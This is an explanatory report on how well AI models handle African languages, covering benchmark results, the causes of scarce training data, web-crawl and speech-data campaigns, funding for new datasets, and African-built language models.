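Extra training does not help all languages equally. *WaxalNet* (2026) reports the share of letters that models got wrong after further training in 19 African languages. The best model got 2.8 per cent wrong in Luganda and 23.5 per cent wrong in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana.

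### Do scores follow the amount of training data?

Azime and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores in the 14 AfroBench-Lite languages with the amount of text each has in FineWeb-2. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. Swahili had the most text and the best scores, and Wolof was among the weakest.

They call this only partial support for the idea that data explains performance. With 14 languages, a measured correlation of 0.64 could arise even if the true value were as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.85. FineWeb-2 is also only a stand-in for GPT-4o's unpublished training text.

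In speech recognition, Whisper did badly in Bambara, but Meta's models, which had trained on a very small amount of it, did much better. Kinyarwanda and Swahili, which had the lowest error rates in AfriVox-v2, are among the African languages with the most recorded speech. So is Luganda, but Gemini 3 Flash's error rate in Luganda was 31.5 per cent, higher than in Hausa or Yoruba, which have far fewer recordings.

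Similarity to a well-supported language can also make up for scarce text. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, but models usually lose less accuracy in it than in Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba, probably because its vocabulary is largely English. The amount of data clearly matters, but these results can't separate its effect from those of tokenizers, data quality and similarity to English. Adebara and colleagues blame government language policy for the lack of data, but a link between data and scores doesn't show that policy caused the shortage.

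### Translated questions and local knowledge

MMLU includes questions on American law and history. A Yoruba translation of it tests whether a model can understand Yoruba, but a model can score well without knowing much about Nigeria. Translated tests also often contain borrowed words, which might make the questions easier for a model than ordinary Yoruba would.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate models' language ability from their factual knowledge of a country. Speakers of Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in these languages, mainly on population and health statistics. The team asked eight models the same questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, in those four languages and English. If a model gave the right figure in English but not in Yoruba, its problem was language, while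 a model that was wrong in every language probably hadn't learned the figure.

When asked in English, the models averaged about 50 per cent on questions about Britain and the United States but only 20 per cent on questions about Nigeria. When asked in Yoruba, they averaged about 27 and 11 per cent respectively. On the Nigerian questions, missing knowledge therefore lowered scores more than the switch to Yoruba did. Letting the models answer in English made almost no difference.

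Language made much less difference for the strongest models. GPT-5.6 scored 28 per cent on the Nigerian questions in English, 29 in Hausa, 31 in Igbo and 22 in Yoruba. There were only 100 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little. Mistral Large 3's score fell from 17 per cent in English to 2 per cent in both Igbo and Yoruba.

Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models fail to learn Nigerian statistics because governments publish them in tables inside PDF files. Another possible reason is that some models were trained too early, since 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a 2024 health survey whose final report appeared in 2025. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models did no better on questions about the 2006 census, but there were only three such questions. The models also had to answer from memory, so a chatbot that can search the web might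 do much better.

Results depend heavily on the subject. In a separate English test covering all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 scored 96 per cent on culture, 98 per cent on politics and 26 per cent on statistics. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), which tests knowledge of everyday culture in 15 African languages, found that language was the bigger obstacle, the opposite of NaijaFacts' conclusion. The two findings are compatible because a model can answer a cultural question correctly in English but fail to retrieve the same fact in Igbo, while changing the language will not help with a statistic it never learned.

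### Does ChatGPT recognise only 10 to 20 per cent of Hausa sentences?

This claim appears in TRT World's *AI is finally trying to speak African languages* (8 August 2025). The article attributes it only to "research" and does not name a study, a test or a version of ChatGPT. The original source has not been found.

"Recognises" could mean that ChatGPT understands a sentence or, as seems more likely, that it can name the language. When Adebara and colleagues asked models to identify the language of sentences from 517 African languages, GPT-4o was right 20.6 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.3 per cent. These figures are close to the claimed range, but they cover all the languages together, so the match may be a coincidence.

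The claim, as a statement about understanding, was already wrong for newer models when TRT World published it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes results on multiple-choice science questions translated into Hausa. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 26.1 per cent, about the same as guessing, but GPT-4o scored 75.4 per cent, which it could not have done if it had understood only a fifth of the sentences. GPT-5.6 scored similarly in Hausa and English on NaijaFacts, which also contradicts the claim.

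### Content moderation

Weak language tools can affect people who never use a chatbot, because social media companies rely on software to find harmful posts. Bereket Tsegay, a TikTok moderator in Kenya, spoke Amharic but also had to judge videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka, which he did not understand. Chamisa, citing a report in the *Christian Science Monitor*, writes that he usually left a video up if it looked harmless and nobody had reported it, and took it down if many people had. Under that rule, a spoken threat in Dinka could stay online, and hostile users could get a harmless video removed by reporting it together.

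The evidence that poor language software wrongly removes posts is weaker. TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya between January and March 2025, mostly through automated systems, but the total does not show how many removals were mistakes or which languages the videos were in. Jackson Busolo, a Kenyan who posts about politics in Swahili, lost his account that February and got it back on appeal without an explanation. Language may not have been the reason he lost it, especially since Swahili is among the African languages that AI handles best. Chamisa, whose company builds moderation tools for African languages, reports that TikTok declined to say which of them its own tools cover.

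## Is colonial language policy the cause, or are income, markets and state support?

Many researchers blame colonial language policy for the shortage of text and tools in African languages. Ajao (2026), in *Power Asymmetries, Bias, and AI*, argues that this policy favoured European languages in schools, government and publishing, which influenced which languages people standardised, archived and later digitised. Ajao does not test this against other explanations. Many speakers of African languages are also poor, can often read English or French, and live under governments that have done little for those languages since independence. Any of these factors could cause a similar shortage, though each would produce a somewhat different pattern.

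| Possible main cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Colonial policy | A country that escaped colonial rule has much more text in its own languages, and former British colonies have more than former French ones |
| Speakers' income | Languages with richer speakers do better, whatever the government's policy |
| Bilingual customers | Languages have few tools if most of their speakers can also read English or French |
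| State and institutional support | Languages of schools, offices and broadcasting do better than other languages of the same size |
| A long written tradition | Languages with an old literature do better, even without state support today |
| Number of speakers | Resources rise in proportion to speakers, so the amount per speaker is similar everywhere |

Colonial language policy may also have led to some of the other causes. French colonial schools taught in French rather than Wolof, and Senegal kept French as the main language of its schools after independence. Wolof's small literature, its weak state support and its speakers' habit of reading French may all result partly from that policy. A statistical comparison that held all three constant would then leave out most of the policy's effect, while one that ignored income could count the effects of poverty as effects of the policy.

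### The argument that policy shapes data

Adebara and colleagues make the most detailed case for blaming language policy, both its colonial origins and what governments do now. They argue that governments working in English, French or Portuguese publish in those languages, as do major newspapers. This, they say, leaves little text in African languages, so researchers build few datasets for them and models perform badly.

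The Sahara benchmark paper's main evidence for the link to policy is the 45 languages that have data for more than language identification in the benchmark. It says these "generally hold official status or are spoken by a significant majority" in their countries. But official status and a large number of speakers are rival explanations. Amharic has both, so its 11 datasets fit either explanation.

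Adebara and colleagues show only a loose association between language policy and data. They did not compare official languages with unofficial ones of similar size, or control for speakers' income or the length of a language's written tradition. They also don't say how many official languages have no datasets.

Some languages with no official status have data in the Sahara benchmark. One is Ghomálá', which about a million people speak in Cameroon, where the official languages are English and French. Sahara has Ghomálá' data for translation and for finding names in text because Masakhane's researchers chose to work on the language. Another project made translation data for five Ugandan languages, including Acholi and Lugbara.

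South Africa provides better evidence that language policy can help to produce data. Sahara includes data for finding names in text in ten of the country's official languages, including Afrikaans. According to Adelani, this data comes from government documents. Because the state publishes in these languages, researchers had text to label even in Southern Ndebele and Venda, which have fewer speakers than most of the others.

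### Statistical comparisons across the world's languages

None of the large statistical studies measures colonial policy directly, but several compare the effects of speaker numbers, income and institutional support. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) examined 6,420 languages using data from late 2021. It used Ethnologue's categories, in which a large language has more than a million speakers and a mid-sized one has 10,000 to a million. An "institutional" language has the support of schools, government or other institutions. A "stable" language lacks this support, but children still learn it at home. Hugging Face is a website where developers share datasets and models.

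| Type of language | Number of languages | Have a Wikipedia edition | Have a dataset on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, institutional | 217 | 67% | 56% |
| Large, stable | 133 | 18% | 7% |
| Mid-sized, institutional | 208 | 22% | 12.5% |
| Mid-sized, stable | 1,700 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Mid-sized languages with institutional support were slightly more likely to have a Wikipedia edition than large languages without such support. This is good evidence that the number of speakers is not the main cause, but it does not separate the effect of institutional support from that of wealth. Ranathunga and de Silva also looked at Google's mBERT and Facebook's XLM-R, two widely used multilingual models of the time. Excluding the large institutional languages, three-quarters of the languages in these models were European.

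Institutional support often wasn't enough to get African languages into the two models. They left out about 130 large institutional languages, 51 per cent of them African. Ranathunga and de Silva found that languages from Europe and from the Indo-European family generally had more resources. The effects of region and family are hard to separate because most European languages are Indo-European.

They also compared the number of Wikipedia articles in a language with the total GDP of its speakers. The correlation was 0.56, against 0.52 for the number of speakers. Squaring these figures shows that GDP can account for about 32 per cent of the variation in article numbers, and the number of speakers for about 27 per cent. That difference is too small to show that income matters more, especially since total GDP depends partly on how many speakers a language has.

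In *ABAQUS*, a newer index, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 by combining text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated sentences. The scores correlated about equally with number of speakers (rank correlation 0.46) and with vitality (0.45), which measures how secure a language is and how far institutions support it. The correlation with vitality is partly circular, because the highest vitality levels go to languages that people already use in government, the media or schools, where much of the text comes from.

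Indonesian, which ranks eleventh in the same index, is a standard form of Malay that Indonesia adopted in place of Dutch, the language of its colonial rulers. A former colony can therefore develop a well-resourced national language. But Indonesia also has more than 270 million people and a larger economy than any African country, so language policy is unlikely to be the only reason for Indonesian's high rank.

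Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models on Hugging Face that list each language. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained about 30 per cent of the variation in the number of models. A language with ten times as many speakers had, on average, only about twice as many models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million speakers.

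When Occhini and colleagues added other possible causes to their analysis, four factors clearly predicted the number of models: the number of speakers, the existence of a Bible translation, the amount of translated text and the amount of recorded speech. Institutional status did not. State support may still matter, since it could help produce the text and recordings that the analysis already includes.

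The Bible result needs similar care because developers often train multilingual models on Bible translations. A translation can therefore put a language on a model's list of languages even if nobody has built a tool specifically for its speakers. *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023) points out that such religious texts have close ties to colonial missions. Colonial rule kept many African languages out of higher schooling and government, but the missions of that period also produced some of the text that developers now use.

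Wealth and infrastructure seem to matter even after allowing for existing data. Occhini and colleagues combined internet use, education and the Human Development Index, which itself includes income, into one measure. When they included this measure and a measure of existing language resources in the same calculation, the two predicted the number of models about equally well. The study cannot show how much of this is due to income, because richer countries also tend to have better schools and internet access.

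*TiEBe* (2025), which tested models on notable events in different countries, provides another sign that wealth matters. When the questions were in a country's own language, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.77 with GDP and little relationship with population. Some of this must be because the media report more on events in rich countries. But the correlation with GDP was weaker when the questions were in English, which suggests that language also played a part.

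### Comparing African languages

Global averages mix countries with very different histories, so comparing languages that share a government or a former colonial ruler is more revealing. The table uses Adelani's figures for CC100-XL, a collection of web text that Meta built to train a language model. Speaker counts include second-language speakers, and the count for Swahili comes from Ethnologue.

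| Language | Speakers (millions) | Web text (MB) | MB per million speakers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 17 | 3,040 | 179 | Official in South Africa |
| Somali | 22 | 1,560 | 71 | Official in Somalia and Ethiopia |
| Swahili | 95 | 3,190 | 34 | Official in Tanzania and three other countries |
| Malagasy | 18 | 380 | 21 | Official in Madagascar |
| Amharic | 57 | 850 | 15 | Official in Ethiopia |
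| Hausa | 77 | 420 | 5.5 | National language in Nigeria |
| Zulu | 28 | 140 | 5.0 | Official in South Africa |
| Yoruba | 46 | 140 | 3.0 | National language in Nigeria |
| Wolof | 12 | 30 | 2.5 | National language in Senegal |
| Oromo | 37 | 90 | 2.4 | Official in Ethiopia |
| Tswana | 14 | 30 | 2.1 | Official in South Africa, national in Botswana |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 121 | Not included | – | None |

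Only large differences in this table mean much, because the figures depend heavily on how the collection was filtered. Afrikaans and Swahili have similar amounts of text here, but in OSCAR, which was filtered more strictly, Afrikaans has 47 MB and Swahili has 1.3 MB.

Amharic is the best test of whether escaping colonial rule was enough for a language to build up text. Ethiopia remained independent apart from the Italian occupation of 1936 to 1941, and Amharic had a long-established script and state support. Yet Amharic has less text per speaker than Somali, Swahili or Malagasy. *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* describes poor early software support for non-Latin scripts, which may be one reason. If people typed Amharic in Latin letters instead, language detectors could easily have missed it. Ethiopia also teaches in English after primary school, so English can dominate higher education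 even in a country that Britain never colonised.

Amharic has about six times as many megabytes of text per speaker as Oromo, even though both languages are from Ethiopia. Megabytes overstate the gap, which is probably nearer four times, because an Amharic character takes three bytes but usually stands for both a consonant and a vowel. The government of Haile Selassie, who ruled until 1974, promoted Amharic and kept Oromo out of schools and official business. The gap supports the argument that policy matters, but this policy was Ethiopian rather than European. Amharic speakers are also more likely to live in cities and have office jobs, which may also have contributed.

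Somali had no official written standard until 1972, when Somalia's military government chose a Latin alphabet. The government then switched administration and schools to Somali and ran a mass literacy campaign. Somali and Oromo are related languages whose speakers are poor, and both now use Latin letters, but Somali has about 30 times as much text per speaker. This strongly suggests that government policy can matter more than income or a long written tradition. However, the state collapsed in 1991, and many Somalis have since moved to richer countries, where they have better internet access, so schooling alone does not explain the amount of Somali text online.

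Tanzania also shows how much a government can do for a language, but Swahili was already widespread there and colonial officials had governed in it. Colonial policy therefore helped Swahili, while it held many other African languages back. Swahili has a large amount of text despite its speakers' low incomes, and state support or its large number of speakers could explain this equally well.

In South Africa, Afrikaans has about 36 times as much text per speaker as Zulu and about 85 times as much as Tswana, although all three have had equal status as official languages since the 1990s. Afrikaans became an official language in 1925 and had decades of support from state schools, universities and broadcasters. Apartheid governments also taught Black children in their own languages in primary school, but in a segregated and badly funded system. Afrikaans speakers are also richer on average, so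 the comparison cannot separate the effects of income and state support. It does count against explaining the gap only by customers' bilingualism, because most Afrikaans speakers also know English.

Income explains the shortage of text in Tswana less well. Tswana is the main language of Botswana, one of the richer countries in sub-Saharan Africa, but it has less text per speaker than almost any other language in the table. Botswana has only about 2.4 million people and uses English for official business. A fairly high national income evidently does not produce much text in a language if people do most of their official writing in another.

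France ruled both Madagascar and Senegal, but Malagasy has about eight times as much text per speaker as Wolof. Madagascar is the poorer country, so income does not explain the difference. Malagasy has official status, nearly everyone in the country speaks it, and its written tradition predates French rule. Any of these could account for its lead.

Nigerian Pidgin is the clearest evidence that having many speakers is not enough for a language to get language technology. It has more speakers than any other language in the table but no text in the collection. Occhini and colleagues found only ten models for it on Hugging Face. It has no official status, no widely taught spelling and few first-language speakers, and most people who write it can also write English. Language detectors often mistake it for English. Pidgin fits several of the other explanations, so it cannot help us choose between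 them.

The table shows little sign that British primary-school policy led to more text online. Former British colonies used local languages in primary schools much more than French ones did, but Yoruba and Tswana have about as much text per speaker as Wolof. This is a weak test because it covers only a dozen languages. Both empires also used European languages for higher schooling, so they may have had a similar effect in the long run.

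### The market argument

A company may leave out African languages because it can already reach its paying customers in English or French. A bank in Abidjan, for example, needs an app for people with bank accounts, many of whom went to school in French. A Baoulé version would cost extra to build and maintain but might bring in few new customers.

The cost of adding a language matters even more to international firms. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) estimates the economy behind each official language of the European Union by multiplying each country's GDP by the share of its people who speak the language. Portuguese accounts for about $2.55 trillion, mostly from Brazil and Portugal. Angola and Mozambique add about $68 billion, less than 3 per cent. A company that has built a Portuguese product for Brazil can offer it in Luanda at little extra cost, but a version in Umbundu, a major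 Angolan language, would need new data and testing.

Comparing Denmark with Angola and Mozambique shows how much purchasing power matters. Danish has only 5.6 million speakers, but Denmark's GDP is about $399 billion. Angola and Mozambique have more than 70 million people and a combined GDP of about $124 billion, spread across dozens of languages. A firm would have good reason to choose Danish even if colonial governments had never run schools in Angola or Mozambique.

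But most Danes speak good English, so firms could reach many of them without using Danish. Firms still translate into Danish because Danes went to school in it, read it every day and expect to use it. Businesses can do without their customers' first language mainly when those customers do most of their reading in a second one.

Critics of the market argument say that schooling creates demand. If an Ivorian learned to read in French and was never taught to read Baoulé, choosing the French app is weak evidence of which language that person would have preferred after a different education. This convincingly explains where demand comes from, but it does not refute the market argument, because a company has to sell to the customers who exist now, and a Baoulé-speaking farmer may still be too poor to interest it. Better schooling would increase the number of readers long before it closed the income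 gap.

Low commercial demand is a weaker excuse for governments than for companies, because governments have a duty to serve people who cannot pay. *AI for eGovernance* (2026) reports that digital services in many African states still mainly use the official languages inherited from colonial rule. In South Africa, speakers of indigenous languages face mistranslated policy terms and rely on relatives or other helpers to complete online forms. But translation would not solve every problem. The paper links low use of online services among older Kenyans to poor digital skills, lack of confidence and weak infrastructure.

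Companies and developers do not always choose languages by market size. Occhini and colleagues note that Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in May 2013, when Somali and Igbo had no machine translation. Personal interest and publicity can apparently matter more than millions of potential users.

### Which languages do Africans choose online?

If people prefer English or French online even when African-language tools work well, demand would explain more of the gap. There seems to be no representative survey that could settle this. Researchers have collected tweets in more than a dozen African languages, so people do write in them, but the tweets don't show how often people choose English instead.

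Adebara and colleagues describe social media as more flexible than newspapers or government websites. They say that missing keyboards, spell-checkers and translation tools often lead people to mix an African language with English or French. This may be true of some users, but many Africans also mix languages when they talk, so much of the mixing online is probably ordinary bilingual habit rather than a response to missing tools.

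The choice of language also depends on the audience. A Yoruba speaker might send her mother a voice message in Yoruba, joke with friends in Pidgin and post about an election in English so that people across Nigeria can read it. A web crawler would most likely find only the election post, so she would look like an English user in public text even though she communicated mostly in other languages.

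Software that assigns each post a single language may also count a half-Hausa post as English. The available data therefore probably understates how much people use African languages online, but no one knows by how much.

Ranathunga and de Silva suggest that people are more likely to write in their own language on a site whose menus are in that language. They did not test this, and the languages that Facebook and Google support tend to be those that already have many writers. A trial that gave some users a Hausa menu and others an English one would be better evidence than comparing languages with and without menus.

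### How much weight can each cause bear?

Sustained use in schools, administration and publishing best explains the differences between African languages. It fits Somali's and Amharic's leads over Oromo and, together with income, Afrikaans' lead over Zulu. Legal recognition on its own explains much less, as Tswana shows. A government has to teach and publish in a language long enough for many people to become comfortable writing it.

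Income matters more in explaining why small European languages are so far ahead. It gives companies a reason to serve Danish speakers, and it pays for schools, publishers and research. Within Africa, income is a poor predictor of how much text a language has. Somali and Malagasy have far more text per speaker than Tswana, which is spoken in richer countries. The number of speakers has a moderate effect, accounting for roughly 30 per cent of the differences in model counts worldwide, but Nigerian Pidgin is neglected despite having over 100 million speakers.

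Demand from bilingual customers helps explain companies' decisions today, especially where speakers are poor and learned to read in English or French. It cannot be a general explanation, because Danish and Afrikaans speakers are also widely bilingual. A long written tradition seems to matter least on its own. Somali has hardly any, yet it has far more text per speaker than Hausa, which has a much older tradition, mostly in Arabic script.

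Colonial policy is a strong explanation for why English, French and Portuguese became the languages of higher schooling and government in most African countries, but a much weaker one for why one African language now has more text than another. Most governments have also had more than 60 years to change the policies they inherited, and Somalia changed a great deal in only a few years. The evidence therefore supports blaming language policy for much of the gap, but not blaming colonial governments alone. No study has yet measured how much of the gap would remain if African countries had the same policies and higher incomes.

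## Is the gap closing?

African languages have more text, speech and software than they did five years ago. That growth alone doesn't show whether they are catching up with English, or whether the new resources cover more than a few of them. Suppose African languages have 1 million web pages and English has 700 million. If the African total doubles while English grows by 10 per cent, English goes from having 700 times as many pages to 385 times as many, but the difference grows from 699 million pages to 768 million. If all the new African pages are in Swahili, the other African languages have no more pages than before.

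Setswana, spoken in South Africa and Botswana, has made progress. When GPT-3 was still the leading language model, the best training data available for Setswana or Sepedi might have been a few hundred headlines from the South African state broadcaster's Facebook page, according to Quartz's *South African scientists use news headlines to power AI*. GPT-3 was trained on more than 290 billion English words. According to *BOTS-LM* (2024), researchers had trained a Setswana model on over 14 million tokens by 2023. Several of the collections they used dated from 2012 to 2016, so part of the progress came from combining text that already existed. Meanwhile, developers began training general-purpose models on trillions of tokens.

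Alabi and colleagues report that publications on African languages quadrupled in five years, but NLP as a whole also grew, so African languages' share of the field may have risen much less. The best evidence that the gap is closing is that the leading commercial models now answer test questions in Swahili and Yoruba nearly as well as in English. Yu and colleagues note that open models, which anyone can download, trail commercial ones by the widest margin in African languages. For now, this progress therefore depends heavily on a few companies.

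### How Masakhane began

Masakhane ("we build together" in isiZulu), the pan-African research community behind many of the datasets described earlier, started in 2019. Its early members worked with very little money. African languages had almost no datasets at the time, according to AI4D's *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*. Chair (2026), in *Linguistic Diversity*, recalls that advocates of African-language AI were laughed out of rooms by people who thought Africa's real problem was internet access.

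In Masakhane's method, speakers of a language make the data and can become authors of the research. For the language-identification test CommonLID, the Common Crawl Foundation and two other AI organisations held an online event with Masakhane in June 2025, as Ortiz Suarez describes, where speakers labelled text in African languages. The organisers offered contributors authorship of the resulting paper. A Hausa speaker can spot a mislabelled line that a researcher abroad would miss. Authorship gives a student a publication, but it is worth much less to a farmer who records her voice for a speech dataset.

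By 2026 the community had published translation tools for more than 48 African languages, according to African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026).

The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which Chair directs, grew out of this community and gives grants. It aims to improve datasets for at least 50 languages, and iAfrica reports that the Hub also aims to reach one billion Africans by 2029. These targets are compatible because about 50 major languages have nearly a billion speakers, as Gwadabe and Taban point out in *From Data to Impact*. Even if the Hub met both targets, it could leave out about 2,000 smaller languages.

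### The Common Crawl campaign

Common Crawl starts each crawl from an incomplete list of known sites and follows links from there. Since late 2024, it has asked people to send in addresses of sites in their languages.

Data Science for Social Impact organised a campaign of this kind for Africa, in which 85 contributors in 19 countries chose 700 starting addresses in 34 languages. The crawl collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains and gained 343,000 African-language pages. The number of Setswana pages rose by 279 per cent, pages in Sango, the main language of the Central African Republic, by 259 per cent, and Luganda pages by 160 per cent.

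The group also reports a "38-fold expansion in African domains". Dividing 15,561 by 38 gives about 410, which is probably the number of separate domains on the starting list. The 38-fold figure can't refer to growth in Africa's share of the archive.

Most of the pages from those domains were not in an African language that the software recognised. Even if all 343,000 new pages came from those domains, the new pages made up only 1.2 per cent of the 28.75 million. African websites are mostly in English or French, so a crawler that finds more of them also finds more English and French. Common Crawl's software recognises only 28 African languages, so it could not have correctly labelled pages in at least six of the 34 languages that contributors chose.

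The large percentages also obscure how uneven the gain was. A language that goes from 1,000 to 3,790 pages grows by 279 per cent but adds only 2,790 pages. Swahili grew by just 45 per cent but added about 91,000 pages, reaching about 294,000. That was more than a quarter of the total gain, and Swahili was already among the best supplied languages.

Part of the jump may have made up for a poor crawl before it. The record share of 0.057 per cent, in January 2026, was 18.5 per cent above the previous record. If that crawl had about 2.2 billion pages, roughly 1.25 million were in African languages. That would be 343,000 more than in the previous crawl, an increase of nearly 40 per cent, or about twice the increase over the old record.

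At 18.5 per cent growth a year, African languages would need about 12 years to reach Danish's share of the archive and 39 years to reach English's. These figures only illustrate the size of the gap, since nothing suggests that such growth will continue for decades.

### Did the gain last?

There seems to be no published comparison of African languages in the crawls after January 2026. In October 2026, Data Science for Social Impact was still quoting the January share.

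The closest official figures count pages by country domain, not by language. In Common Crawl, African domains held 0.50 per cent of pages in 2021, 0.43 per cent in 2023, 0.63 per cent in 2025 and 0.61 per cent in early 2026. The 2023 drop probably came from the crawl itself, because Britain's share also fell that year, from 1.75 to 0.77 per cent, and was back above 2 per cent the next year. Growth measured from 2023 therefore looks larger than it was. The slight fall in 2026 is weak evidence about African languages, because many African sites use .com addresses and most pages on African domains are in European languages.

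Experience with Arabic suggests that gains can be lost. In 2026 researchers in Qatar gave Common Crawl a list of 30,000 Arabic-language domains taken from its own past archives. Its staff removed the unsuitable ones and looked for the remaining 19,001 in the three most recent crawls. They found 8,772, or 46 per cent, and 801 of those no longer had detectable Arabic. A site that Common Crawl visited once may be missing a year later. Donated addresses stay on the starting list, which should help, but someone has to keep replacing those that stop working.

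The Qatari list was also 43 times as long as the African one. Arabic annotators can share one written standard, but ten annotators, paid or volunteer, would need native knowledge of dozens of languages to do the same work for Africa. By September 2025, Common Crawl's wider appeal for languages other than English had brought in over 4,700 web addresses from 67 people, according to Vaughan.

### Who is paying for new data?

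African Next Voices, the largest recent speech project, released 9,000 hours of recordings in 2025. *African languages for AI* (The Conversation, 2025), written by the project's leaders, says that the Gates Foundation provided most of the money and Meta some of it. The project recorded prepared and spontaneous speech and paid its speakers. In February 2026, Google released WAXAL, an open speech dataset in 21 African languages.

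Other projects are at an earlier stage:

- In January 2026 the Masakhane Hub asked for proposals to record speech in 18 languages and to build collections of images, text and speech in 40, TechAfrica News (2026) reported.
- In June the World Bank, with Gates Foundation support, began a project to bring Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, into AI models, according to Whitehead (2026), in *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*.
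- In July the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo joined the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, in a plan to build AI models on a Nigerian template, as Whitehead (2026), in *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*, reported.

The July plan is unusual because African governments are taking part. Most of the other money comes from American foundations and companies.

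LINGUA Africa covers the most languages. The Masakhane African Languages Hub runs it with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Each project can receive up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, though some receive only credits. Funding now seems scarcer than people with proposals. The Hub received over 800 applications, according to its *Announcement successful applicants*, and accepted 26, or about 3 per cent. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of the applications came from Africa. In its 2025 call, the Hub shortlisted 93 applicants and made four grants, according to Tech Economy's *APPLY*.

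### Does the money go to the same languages?

As a rough test of whether the gap is closing, the table divides each project's languages by whether they are on Belay and colleagues' list of 17 languages with more than 20 research papers each. For African Next Voices, it uses the 17 languages that the project's leaders name, one fewer than the usual count.

| Project | On the list of 17 | Not on the list |
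|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices | Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin, Sepedi, Sesotho, Setswana, Xhosa, Yoruba, Zulu | Bambara, Dholuo, Kalenjin, Kikuyu, Maasai, Ndebele, Somali, Venda |
| LINGUA Africa | Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Oromo, Swahili, Tigrinya, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba, Zulu | 40 others |
| World Bank | None | Chichewa |

The new money is also going to languages outside the usual 20 or so. In LINGUA Africa, 15 of the 26 projects include none of the 17 well-studied languages. If every project had the same budget and divided it equally among its languages, those 17 would receive about 23 per cent of the total. Grant sizes are not public, so the real share could differ.

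Still, some languages appear repeatedly. The next table uses the project descriptions in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*. It groups Pulaar and Pular under Fula, Nyanja under Chichewa, and one project's four Hausa dialects under Hausa. This gives 51 languages, including creoles, two varieties of Arabic and a sign language.

| Number of projects | Languages |
|---|---|
| 5 | Chichewa, Dholuo, Swahili |
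| 4 | Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Wolof |
| 3 | Amharic, Fula, Kikuyu, Luganda, Somali, Twi |
| 2 | Acholi, Kalenjin, Kamba, Krio, Lingala, Maasai, Oromo, Yoruba |
| 1 | 31 others, including Awngi, Ghomálá', Igbo, Tanzanian Sign Language and Zulu |

Twenty languages account for two-thirds of the entries, but only eight of the twenty are on the list of well-studied languages. Dholuo, spoken mainly around Lake Victoria, appears in as many projects as Swahili. A new group of moderately supported languages seems to be forming, many of them in East Africa.

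None of the 26 projects covers Nigerian Pidgin, despite its very large number of speakers, although African Next Voices did record it. Tamazight, Makhuwa in Mozambique and Umbundu in Angola are also missing. Even counting every language in both tables, the projects cover fewer than 60 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages.

Coverage can also be uneven within a language. A tool counted as supporting Hausa may work much better for people in Kano than for people in Sokoto. HausaNLP, a Nigerian research group, is using its grant to adapt speech recognition to the Hausa spoken in Kano, Sokoto, Zaria and Katsina.

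### How much speech is enough?

The first few hundred hours of recordings improve speech recognition far more than later ones. CLEAR Global compiled experiments in which researchers trained speech recognition models on different amounts of data. For Kinyarwanda, one model got 10.9 per cent of words wrong after 100 hours and 9.8 per cent after 200. For Swahili, another model's error rate was 9.7 per cent after 200 hours, and a further 200 hours lowered it by less than one percentage point.

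Across the languages tested, each doubling of the data cut the error rate by roughly 19 per cent. At that rate, a developer would need about 9.5 times as much data, or 3.25 doublings, to halve the errors. CLEAR Global stresses that this estimate is only illustrative, but it suggests that 200 hours of recordings would help a language that has none much more than another 200 hours would help Swahili.

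The recordings also have to be usable. Training on about 140 hours of Kikuyu gave an error rate of 25 per cent, probably because some recordings had no transcript and the transcripts of others used two different codes for letters such as ũ. With 120 noisy hours of Fulani, the best model got 40 per cent of words wrong. Most of the Kinyarwanda recordings had one clear speaker and no background noise, so even the Kinyarwanda results would be worse in a busy clinic.

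The $2.2 million Gates grant for African Next Voices comes to about $240 for each of the project's 9,000 hours, and the true cost was higher because Meta also paid. Even at $240 an hour, 200 hours in each of 2,000 languages would cost roughly $96 million, while LINGUA Africa's cash grants total at most $6.5 million. CLEAR Global therefore seems right that present investment is too small for most African languages. Many small languages also lack a settled spelling or enough people who can transcribe them.

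### What have African-built models achieved?

MzansiLM, a language model from the University of Cape Town, covers all 11 of South Africa's official written languages, including English and Afrikaans. African Business reports that it did better than systems more than ten times its size in tests of writing in isiXhosa. Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) found in *MzansiText and MzansiLM* that the model adapts well when developers train it further for a particular task, but scores close to chance when it has to reason from just a few examples. Lombard describes it as a foundation for other developers and "not a chatbot".

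Vambo AI's co-founder says the company's model, MORENA, predicts African-language text better than a Google model eight times its size (allAfrica, *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages*, 2026). Good prediction makes a model a better starting point for further training, but it does not show how often the model's answers are correct. Ten of MORENA's 12 African languages are on the list of 17 well-studied ones. Models need a lot of existing text, and they seem to spread to new languages more slowly than data collection does.

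A small model can also translate well. Issaka and colleagues trained one with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and it matched or beat Google Translate in several languages, including Yoruba and Twi. They conclude that scarce data is a bigger obstacle for these languages than small model size.

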